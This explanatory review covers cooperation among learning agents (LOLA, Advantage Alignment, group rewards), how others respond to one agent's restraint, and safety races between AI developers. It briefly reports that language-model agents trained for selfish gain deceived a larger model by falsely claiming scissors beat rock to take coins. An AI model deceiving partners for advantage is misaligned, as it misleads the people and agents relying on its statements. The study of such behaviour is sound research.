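The number α sets how lenient the agent is. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and α = 0.05, T is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9. A constant defector soon brings the agent's average below 1.9 and from then on gets only 1 point a round. A partner can restore cooperation by cooperating while the agent defects, which raises the agent's average. But a partner that defects in slightly under 5% of rounds never triggers retaliation and averages almost 2.05 points a round.

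Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in the long run, this agent cooperates fully with a cooperator. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below T gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires that average rewards settle at a rate that doesn't depend on how the game began.

In shorter games, the agent can mistake luck for cooperation. One test used a version of the video game Pong in which a player that scored got 1 point and the other lost 2. In a riskier version, the other player instead had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same average loss. In the ordinary version, the agent's partner did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. In the risky version, the partner did 5.7 points better by defecting, because the agent often hadn't yet suffered the losses that would have made it retaliate. The earlier switching agent, which estimates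 the effects of a move in advance, rewarded cooperation about equally in both versions.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Both of these agents follow a rule their designers wrote. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tried to have agents learn reciprocity for themselves. Their method, LOLA, makes each learner account for its influence on how the other agent learns, which standard learners ignore.

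Write a for the numbers that define A's policy (p and q in the earlier example), b for those that define B's, and V_A and V_B for the players' expected scores. An ordinary learner changes a to raise V_A(a, b). A LOLA learner changes it to raise

V_A(a, b + Δb), where Δb = η × ∂V_B/∂b.

Here Δb is the next change that B would make to its policy if it were an ordinary learner, and η is B's learning rate. B's score depends on how A plays, so Δb depends on a. A therefore changes a in proportion to

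∂V_A/∂a + (∂V_A/∂b) × (∂Δb/∂a).

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies what A gains from a change in B's policy by A's effect on that change.

In the earlier example, with b = 1/2 and p = q, the first term is −0.5 for both p and q. A gains 2 points for each unit that b goes up. Each unit of p adds 2η to the next change in b, and each unit of q subtracts 2η. The sum is therefore −0.5 + 4η for p and −0.5 − 4η for q. If η = 0.25, these are +0.5 and −1.5, so A returns more of B's cooperation and forgives fewer defections. This moves A toward tit-for-tat, which LOLA agents learned in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022).

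However, LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, so two players who both use it are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape the other's learning without adapting to being shaped. COLA corrects this inconsistency, while the method in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule. LOLA also needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and Piche and colleagues note that its computing needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. That makes it impractical for language models.

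### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to influence a partner's learning. An agent's advantage is how much better a move turned out for it than its average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Leaving aside a discount factor, Advantage Alignment replaces A's advantage with

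A's advantage now + β × (sum of A's recent advantages) × (B's advantage now).

Suppose β = 1 and a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for A and +2 for B. If A's recent advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes the move more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes it less likely. A therefore learns to help its partner when A has recently done well and to stop when it has done badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy closely resembled tit-for-tat.

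Piche and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, and trained it eight times for each game. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and these roles vary from round to round. Each player knows only part of what determines the roles, so the players exchange messages before requesting coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Two players who always ask for everything average 27.5 points each per round, compared with 50 if they always leave the coins to whoever values them more.

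The researchers compared three kinds of training: ordinary reinforcement learning (selfish), the same method with the two players' total as the reward (group reward), and Advantage Alignment.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group reward and group reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Group reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
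| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and group reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to selfish agents and still got most of the benefit of cooperating with each other. They also exploited agents trained on the group's reward, so this training doesn't make agents fair to partners that never retaliate.

To test whether a new selfish agent could exploit an Advantage Alignment agent, the researchers trained selfish learners against a fixed one, and these learned to cooperate. Learners trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it instead. Some falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled them to the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim.

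The training itself was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

The method also extends to more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies A's recent advantages by the current advantages of all the other agents. If one member of a group free-rides and A does badly as a result, this term weakens A's help to everyone, so members who didn't free-ride are punished too, as in the public goods game.

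### Working out the partner during the game

LOLA and Advantage Alignment both build in assumptions about how the partner learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues dropped these assumptions in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a wide variety of partners. Because the agents didn't know which partner they would meet, they had to work it out from the partner's moves. They learned to do this and to play a best response within a single game, without any change to their parameters.

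This removes the cause of the original failure. If B adapts during the game, A's influence on B affects A's rewards in that same game, so ordinary reinforcement learning takes it into account. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with varied partners is a scalable way to learn cooperation. Variety also mattered in the experiments by Piche and colleagues, where agents sometimes trained against earlier versions of themselves. Without those earlier versions, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up playing greedily in one of the two division games.

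### Rewarding cooperation itself

A developer can also reward an agent for cooperating instead of training it to reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that receives the pair's total as its reward learns to cooperate unconditionally, because cooperating always raises the total. This explains why the group-reward agents in Trust-and-Split did so well together and so badly against selfish ones. Still, a group-reward agent and a selfish agent earned 68.1 points between them, more than the 56.2 earned by an Advantage Alignment agent and a selfish one.

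Tennant and colleagues (2025) instead studied rewards for moral conduct. The resulting policy depends on how moral conduct is defined. Rewarding concern for everyone's total again favours unconditional cooperation. But suppose the reward only subtracts 2 points for defecting against a cooperator. An agent then gets 2 points for cooperating with a cooperator and 1 for defecting against it, while defection remains the best response to a defector. The agent does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate more than half the time. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if enough others do, but defecting is safer. Training with this reward can produce a conditional cooperator, which will defect if it expects others to.

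### What a shared reward did to Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter language model to work together. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. They exchange messages and share files while working on tasks in areas such as software, science and finance. Every copy is trained on the sum of all their rewards, so none can gain at the others' expense. The agents therefore get no practice in dealing with a partner that profits by exploiting them.

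After different numbers of training steps, the researchers had groups of copies play games they had not been trained on. The average contribution in a public goods game changed as follows.

| Training step | Contribution without punishment |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 200 | 51% |

Every version of the model contributed generously at the start of a game. At training step 100, nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of games, and from step 150 on, this rose to 71%. When agents could punish each other, though, every version contributed almost the same amount, between 94% and 97%.

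Contributions at step 200 were about the same as at step 50, so these results don't show that the shared reward made the model steadily more selfish. Cooperation declined more clearly in a stag hunt with eight agents and three rounds. Hunting stag succeeded only if at least six agents chose it, while hunting hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Over training, the share of agents that chose stag fell from 98% to 56%, and successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 per game.

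Free-riding can't explain this decline, because an agent that expects the hunt to succeed has no reason to choose hare. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens, but they did not use explicitly selfish language more often. They also seem to have responded to one another. If each had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, about 24% of hunts would have succeeded, but 49% did. Some groups must have kept cooperating while others gave up.

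The agents became more helpful to their teammates during training. The share of team tasks in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But their helpfulness didn't extend to everyone. In a game with two rival teams, agents spent less on harming the other team as training went on, but they kept more for themselves and never put more than 1% of their tokens into a pool that benefited everyone.

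Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to do the same tasks by itself, so they can't tell whether the shared reward or something else in the training caused these changes. The results show that a model can learn to help its team without becoming an unconditional cooperator in other games.

### Unfamiliar partners and new games

The next table compares the methods on resistance to exploitation and on two harder tests: cooperation with unfamiliar partners and behaviour outside the training games.

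| Method | Resists exploitation? | Cooperates with unfamiliar partners? | Keeps its behaviour in new games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching policies | Mostly | Yes, if they cooperate in a compatible way | Needs two new policies for each game |
| Judging by rewards | Yes in long games, not in short, risky ones | Yes, under the same condition | Needs new policies and a new threshold |
| LOLA | Yes, where it learns tit-for-tat | Unreliable if they don't learn as it assumes | No evidence here |
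| Advantage Alignment | Mostly | New learners came to cooperate with it | No evidence here |
| Group reward | No in Trust-and-Split | Yes, even with defectors | Not reliably, judging by Avalon-M1 |

Agents that all try to cooperate can still fail when their partners are unfamiliar. The two methods that use separate cooperative and selfish policies assume that any cooperative policy works with any other. This holds in Coins, where the obvious arrangement is for each player to take its own colour. But if there are several ways to share, two agents trained by different companies may each treat the other's way as defection. Piche and colleagues never paired Advantage Alignment agents from different training runs, so their results don't show whether two separately trained reciprocators would cooperate.

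Reciprocity in one game is also weak evidence of reciprocity in another. When Piche and colleagues prompted untrained models to reciprocate, the models behaved much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the division games. In those games, an agent has to work out what counts as cooperation before it can return it. A developer should therefore test a trained reciprocator in games it hasn't seen and with partners from other training runs, including defectors and partners that never retaliate.

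## How others respond when one agent holds back

When one agent holds back, the others may respond, and the collective outcome depends on both its restraint and their response. Restraint is a strategic substitute if it leads the others to hold back less, and a strategic complement if it leads them to hold back more. Some goals also have a threshold, so one agent's contribution may decide the outcome or be wasted.

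### Users who take up the slack

Suppose n agents draw on a shared resource that is worth less per unit the more they take in total. An agent that takes h while the others take H earns h × (A − H − h), where A is a fixed number. Its best response is

h = (A − H)/2,

so it takes half a unit more for every unit the others give up.

Now one agent cuts its take by x and keeps it there. Each of the others takes y more. From the point of view of any one of them, the rest of the group has given up x and added (n − 2)y, so

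y = (x − (n − 2)y)/2, which gives y = x/n.

Together, the other n − 1 agents replace (n − 1)/n of the cut, and the total falls by only x/n.

With ten agents and A = 110, each agent takes 10 units and earns 100 points. If one stops taking anything, the other nine take 11 each, so the total taken falls by only 1 unit, from 100 to 99. The nine now earn 121 points each, which raises the group's total from 1,000 points to 1,089, but the agent that held back earns nothing. If the others had kept taking 10 units each, the group would have earned 1,800 points.

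When several agents hold back, the m agents that still adjust their use replace m/(m + 1) of what the others give up. Even if five of the ten agents stop completely, total use falls only from 100 units to about 92.

In this situation, an agent can earn more by committing to take a large amount before the others choose than by holding back. If it commits to taking 55 units, the others do best by taking 5.5 each, and it earns about 303 points instead of 100.

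These figures assume that the others settle into a new equilibrium, as they do if they adjust one at a time. If the nine adjust at the same time, each sees that the rest took 10 units less last round and takes 5 more. Total use jumps to 135, well above its level before anyone held back. In the next round all nine take nothing, and in the round after that they take 55 each. Copies of one model that adjust at the same time could produce such swings.

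### Emission cuts

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied this problem for a country that cuts its emissions alone. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Each country cuts emissions until the next unit of cutting would cost it more than it gains. When one country cuts further, another unit of cutting becomes less valuable to the other country, which therefore cuts less. For each extra unit that one country cuts, the other cuts less by

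b/(b + c),

where b is how fast the benefit of another unit falls as total cuts grow, and c is how fast a country's own costs rise. This fraction is always below 1, so total emissions do fall, but by less than the unilateral cut. Hoel also found that total emissions can rise if the countries negotiate afterwards, because a country that has already cut its emissions is in a weaker bargaining position.

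If every unit of emissions does the same harm, b in the fraction is zero and the other country has no reason to change its emissions. Selfish players in the public goods game described earlier don't respond either, because a contribution is worth the same however much the others give. Selfish agents therefore offset another agent's restraint only when that restraint makes their own less valuable.

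Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish this free-riding from carbon leakage, in which polluting production moves to other countries, and from the effects of changes in income. Leakage can happen without anyone knowing who held back. For instance, if AI agents buy computing time on a market, an agent that buys less lowers the price, and the others buy more.

### Private giving

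*On the private provision of public goods* (Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, 1986) shows that a small transfer of wealth between voluntary contributors to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged. If one contributor loses 1 dollar and another gains it, the first can give 1 dollar less and the second 1 dollar more. Everyone then has the same private money and the same public good as before, so nobody wants to change anything. Larger transfers can change the total because contributors cannot reduce their contributions below zero.

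When one person gives more to a shared fund, the others may give less, just as they may take more of a shared resource when one person holds back. Suppose each person has w dollars and wants to maximise their remaining money multiplied by the total given. Their best contribution is (w − what the others give)/2, the earlier formula with w in place of A. If one of ten contributors gives 10 dollars more, the others together give 9 dollars less.

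In Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, participants who were taxed to pay for a public good cut their voluntary gifts by less than the tax, although theory predicts an equal cut. Andreoni concluded that people get some private benefit from giving. An agent that only maximises its points gets no such benefit, so it may follow the theory more closely. Barbieri and Malueg showed that when contributors have private information, the theory changes, and gifts can fall by less than, as much as or more than the outside contribution.

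The order of moves matters too, since an early contributor can give little and rely on a later one to make up for it. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which pairs contributed less in total when they moved in sequence. However, some late contributors punished a low early gift by giving less than would have been best for themselves, and early contributors therefore gave more than the theory predicts. Gächter and his co-authors explain that second movers are willing to punish free-riders but unwilling to reward contributors. A generous first mover in such a game may therefore avoid punishment but gain nothing else.

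### Leading by example

In other experiments, a generous first move does lead others to contribute more. One member of a group playing the public goods game contributes first, and the rest see the amount before they choose their own. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined data from 14 studies in which groups stayed together and the researchers chose leaders at random. Members gave 38% of their tokens on average when everyone chose at once and 51% with a leader. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%. Contributions declined over time in both cases, but groups with a leader continued to give more.

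As before, r is each member's return per token. In a group of n, an extra token costs the leader 1 − r, so the leader gains if each follower responds with at least

(1 − r)/(r(n − 1))

tokens. With r = 0.4, this is 0.5 tokens in a group of four and 0.17 in a group of ten. More followers make leading more worthwhile, whereas more users made restraint on the shared resource almost useless. The requirement of 0.5 is also lower than the 75% matching that a constant giver needed in the earlier example, where the others responded to the group's average instead of to the leader alone.

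Followers in these studies gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. This seems to make leading profitable, but the figure probably overstates the leader's influence, because leaders also respond to what their followers gave in earlier rounds. Compared with members of leaderless groups, leaders gave about 22 percentage points more and followers about 10 points more, so followers' giving rose by less than half as much as leaders' did.

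In a group of four with 20 tokens each and r = 0.4, these averages give a leader 24.3 tokens, a follower 26.7 and a member of a leaderless group 24.5. Having a leader earns the group about 6 more tokens in total, while the leader roughly breaks even. In *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) likewise found that leaders benefit less than followers, who contribute about 79% of what the leader does. He also found that few people are willing to lead.

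### When a first move is a credible signal

A follower may copy a leader out of reciprocity or because the leader seems to know something. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) separated these explanations with 192 students who played in pairs and changed partners every round. A player could keep 1 point or contribute it, and a contribution gave each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. The leader always knew which amount it would be, but the follower knew only in some sessions.

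When the follower doesn't know the value, it can learn about it from the leader's contribution. At a value of 0, a leader that contributes loses a point, so it has no reason to contribute. At 0.75, the leader earns 1 point by keeping its point, 0.75 by contributing alone, and 1.5 if the follower copies its contribution. A follower that sees a contribution can therefore infer that the value is 0.75 or 1.5, an average of about 1.1, so copying is worthwhile.

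The students played much as this reasoning predicts. At a value of 0.75, leaders contributed 75% of the time when followers could see their choice and 15% when they couldn't. Followers who saw a leader contribute did the same 81% of the time, and total contributions were about 50% higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. When both players knew the value, letting the follower see the leader's choice had no effect on total contributions or earnings.

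So reciprocity did not make leading effective in this experiment. It may have done so in the pooled studies, where followers generally knew at least as much as leaders, and groups stayed together for many rounds, which gave followers a reason to keep the leader's goodwill. An agent that meets new partners each time may therefore have little influence by example unless it knows something they don't.

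When one agent makes a sacrifice first, the others can take it as a credible sign of good news only if the agent would not have made it without that news. Suppose one company's agent has learned how much it would lose by using less of a shared resource, and the loss is similar for all companies. If the agent would lose 3 points in the good case and 8 in the bad case, and the others' response would be worth 5 points to it, it will cut back only in the good case, so cutting back is a credible signal. If it would lose 4 points in both cases, it would cut back whatever it had learned, and the others would learn nothing from it.

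Brandt's model applies this to emissions. A country privately learns that cutting is cheap, and because costs are similar everywhere, its cut reveals that cutting is cheap for others too. They respond by cutting more, the reverse of Hoel's result. If costs were unrelated, the others would expect more cuts from a country that showed it could cut cheaply, and would cut less themselves. In a later model, Brandt (2013) found that a cut also leads others to cut more when it signals high damage from pollution.

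The country that moves first is likely to be disappointed by how the others respond. When several countries estimate that response, the one with the highest estimate goes first, and its estimate is probably too high. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the prize. An agent that finds restraint worthwhile when many similar agents have not should therefore expect a weaker response from the others than it first estimated.

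### When a target must be met

In the collective-risk game, a contribution can be wasted, decisive or superfluous, depending on how many others contribute. In one single-round version, six agents have 100 units each, and each can contribute 10. If fewer than three contribute, the group faces a 90% risk of loss.

| How many of the other five contribute | Agent's expected units if it contributes | Agent's expected units if it doesn't | Effect of contributing on the group's total |
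|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | +512 |
| 3 or more | 90 | 100 | −10 |

When a group needs three contributors to reach its target, a second contributor gives a third a reason to join, so contributions are complements until the target is met. After that, the remaining agents have no reason to contribute, so contributions become substitutes.

An agent that doesn't know what the others will do has to estimate how likely its contribution is to decide the outcome. A chance of one in nine is always enough to make contributing worthwhile for the agent itself, and about 2% is enough if it cares about the group's total. If each of the others contributes half the time, the agent is decisive 31% of the time and should contribute. If each contributes 90% of the time, it is decisive less than 1% of the time, and its contribution on average lowers even the group's total.

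### Adaptive players beside fixed ones

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *The art of compensation*, modelled this kind of game with groups of six and the same cost and risk as in the example. Some members were fixed agents that cooperated with a set probability. The others came from a population of 100 adaptive agents, which represented people and copied the higher earners among them.

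The adaptive agents compensated for the fixed agents' behavior. When three contributors were needed and three fixed agents always cooperated, the adaptive agents had no reason to contribute. When the fixed agents never cooperated, the adaptive agents had to meet the target themselves and cooperated more if the risk was high. But when five contributors were needed, adding many highly cooperative fixed agents made the adaptive agents cooperate more, because it brought the target within reach.

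These results are explained by how many adaptive agents remain and how many of them must contribute. In a group of *N* agents that needs *M* contributors, replacing *a* adaptive agents with ones that always cooperate leaves *N* − *a* adaptive agents, of which only *M* − *a* must contribute. If the replacements never cooperate, the group still needs *M* contributors from the remaining *N* − *a*. With *N* = 6 and *M* = 5, two constant cooperators reduce the requirement from five of six adaptive agents to three of four, while two constant defectors make the target impossible to reach because only four agents can contribute.

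Fixed agents that cooperate only some of the time are harder to plan around. In the researchers' equations, all the fixed agents in a group cooperate together or defect together, as copies of one model might. In a group that has three fixed agents and needs three contributors, a third adaptive agent gains by joining two who contribute, unless the fixed agents cooperate more than 89% of the time. Once the adaptive agents stop contributing, the group fails whenever the fixed agents defect. The model's groups succeeded most reliably when the fixed agents almost always cooperated or, at high risk, when they rarely did.

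Terrucha and colleagues describe their model as a thought experiment, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. In that experiment, three of the six members of each mixed group were AI agents that had avoided the loss in earlier games. These groups succeeded no more often than all-human ones, but the people in them kept more money. Some language models also contributed less alongside Grok 4.20, as described earlier. When a group already has enough contributors, contributing less avoids waste, so the problem is less whether the group succeeds than who pays.

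### Restraint that goes too far

If every agent holds back, none is left to take what the others leave. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated villages of ten agents that fished a shared lake and had to eat a fixed amount each round. An agent that ran out of savings starved. The lake held up to 300 fish, and the fish population grew slowly in a harsh environment and three times as fast in a rich one.

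Taking too little can permanently lower the catch, because a fish population has little room to grow when the lake is nearly full. In the rich environment, if agents fish the lake down to 150 each round, the population grows back by 45 fish, or 4.5 per agent. If they leave 270, it grows by only about 16, or 1.6 per agent. Agents that need 2 fish each would then starve even though the lake is nearly full.

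The first simulations used simple rule-based agents. All-altruistic villages, whose members fished less, lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, mixed villages did best, and all-altruistic villages did worse than selfish ones because some members starved. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fishing less, because the two types of agent also differed in how readily they punished others. The paper's text and its list of parameters are inconsistent about which type punished more.

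Next, seven language models played the villagers. Each agent began with a personal rule such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The agents saw one another's effort and payoffs, could punish each other, and voted on a common rule, but nobody told them how their catch affected the lake. In the harsh environment, altruistic starting rules helped the larger models, while the smaller ones soon emptied the lake whatever their rules. In the rich environment, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish rules, because villages that started with altruistic rules sometimes caught too little and starved.

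The choice of model mattered much more than the starting rule. In the rich environment, it explained 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with 2% for the mix of altruistic and selfish agents. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the limit of 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. In one example, GPT-4o's villagers kept voting for an effort of "0.6 or lower", which guarded against taking too much but set no minimum. DeepSeek-R1's villagers eventually settled on 0.6 to 0.65, with support for villagers at risk of starving.

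These results come from ten runs per condition with models from 2024 and 2025. Gupta and colleagues ended a run at the first death, so a short run doesn't mean the whole village starved. Still, the simulations show that an agent should aim for a sustainable level of use, which may mean taking more when the others are taking less than that level.

### Finding out before committing

An agent can partly predict from the payoffs alone how others will respond to its restraint. If its restraint makes further restraint less valuable to others, selfish partners will hold back less. If each unit of restraint has the same value regardless of the total, they won't change their behavior. If benefits arrive only once total restraint reaches a certain level, the agent should estimate how close the group is to that level.

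But the payoffs don't show whether the others are selfish. If one agent takes less, selfish agents would take more, but reciprocators may also take less. The agent can test this with a temporary cut large enough for the response to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose the total taken by the other nine of the ten users from before varies randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 3 units. If the agent cuts its take by 5 units, selfish users should eventually take 4.5 more in total. Over eight rounds with the cut and eight without, that increase would be three times its standard error. With a cut of 1 unit, reaching the same ratio would take 200 rounds of each.

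The agent should switch at random times between cutting back and taking its usual amount, so that it doesn't mistake a general rise in demand for a response to its cuts. It should also give the others time to adjust before it measures, because they may overshoot at first if they all respond at once. If the others' total rises by nearly as much as the agent gave up, making the cut permanent would achieve little. If their total falls, they are probably following the agent's example.

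A short trial can still mislead because others may ignore a cut they expect to be temporary, or may hold back to persuade the agent to make its restraint permanent, then take more once it does. After committing, the agent should therefore keep measuring how much others take and remain able to reverse its decision.

When there is a threshold, a small trial may produce no response until the group is close to the target. The agent can instead ask the others for pledges and offer to contribute if enough of them pledge. In the example with six agents, an offer that takes effect only if exactly two others have made binding pledges avoids both a wasted contribution and an unnecessary one. But if all six agents insist on pledging last, nobody contributes.

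## Safety restraint in a race between AI developers

AI developers compete to build more capable systems first, and safety work can slow them down. A developer that accepts this delay makes its own system safer but also makes a rival more likely to finish first. The effect on overall risk depends on how careful the rival is and how it responds.

### When slowing down raises the risk

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to win a race to build a powerful AI system. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

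| | Careful developer's chance of winning | Risk of disaster if it wins | Risk of disaster if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds back | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The careful one slows and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 1% | 20% | 16.2% |
| The careful one slows and the rival halves its own risk | 20% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |

If the rival doesn't respond to the slowdown, the overall risk rises because the rival, which is the careless developer, now wins 80% of the time. To keep the overall risk from rising, the rival would have to cut its own risk from 20% to about 15.4%. If the rival will either halve its risk or do nothing, slowing down lowers the expected overall risk when the chance of halving is above 46%.

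The rival accounts for 10 of the original 12.5 percentage points of overall risk, so the careful developer can reduce that risk more by changing the rival's behaviour than by improving its own. But small safety improvements by the careful developer can help even if the rival doesn't respond. Cutting its own risk from 5% to 4% lowers the overall risk as long as its chance of winning stays above about 47%.

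The case against slowing down also holds only if the rival is more careless. If both developers start at a 5% risk, the same slowdown lowers the overall risk from 5% to 4.2% even if the rival ignores it. Two equally careful developers might each believe the other is more careless and so refuse to slow down, although either could have reduced the risk alone.

### A race with a single finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams choose. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus s is highest wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

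A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

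s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the figure is 80%.

The next table applies the researchers' formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
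| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk falls when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more, but information about the teams' capabilities can raise it. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to full safety, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

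Armstrong and colleagues calculated what happens when all teams choose their safety levels at the same time, but their assumptions can also be used to calculate what one team could achieve by committing first. Suppose there are two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and one visibly commits to full safety. The other's best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is already likely to win and has less to gain by reducing safety. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the committed team's own chance of a successful project rises from 25% to 33%.

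Safety levels are therefore strategic complements in this example. But if μ = 0.2, so that skill matters little, the same commitment lowers the risk from 90% to 15% but also cuts the committed team's chance of success from 5% to under 3%. The commitment would still prevent most disasters, but a team that cared only about its own payoff would need an outside incentive to make it.

The result also requires the other team to see and believe the commitment. If the other team kept its safety level at 0.5, the risk would fall only to 44%, and the committed team's chance of success would drop to 12.5%.

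### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams can respond to each other during it. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves v times as fast. Teams earn something from their products each round, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A team that skips precautions has a probability p of losing everything it has earned.

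If the race is short and the prize is large, nearly all of a team's payoff comes from the prize. Two safe teams finish in W rounds and split the prize B, so each averages B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams finish v times faster, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings, so each averages (1 − p)vB/(2W). Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/v. If only one team is safe, the unsafe team finishes first and takes the whole prize, subject to the same risk. A team equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival therefore does better by being safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

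With v = 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

| Chance that an unsafe team loses everything | Better for the two teams | Favoured by selection from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Both safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Safe |

Enforcement would help the teams in the middle row, where they would prefer that everyone take precautions but competition rewards skipping them. The calculation counts only the teams' own losses, so if a disaster also harmed other people, society would want safety at lower values of p too.

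Reciprocity doesn't solve the problem in a short race. An unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round against a team that plays tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat team then skips precautions too, but it never catches up because both teams now move at the same speed. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player who cooperates first with a defector loses only one round's payoff. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) concludes that races need further incentives because retaliation can't close the early gap. Retaliation matters more in a long race, where teams earn most of their money along the way.

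According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe team reduces unsafe development when the risk is intermediate, but also discourages beneficial innovation when the risk is low. In the model, punishing unsafe teams only if they had voluntarily committed to safety avoided most of this problem, because teams could decline to commit when the risk was low.

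### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a two-player version of the race. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

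The winner then risked a setback that would erase all its points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept the points it had earned during the race and had no such risk.

Playing safe unconditionally is a poor strategy here, even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once, it wins the whole prize but takes a 10% risk of a setback, so its expected score is 99 points. But if it plays unsafe in the first round and its rival copies it in the second, they tie, and the first player's expected score is only 54.

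Participants played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind in the race. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a separate gamble, had almost no relation to how often they played unsafe.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared these people with language models playing against copies of themselves. They first used 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to check whether a model could follow the game.

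| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

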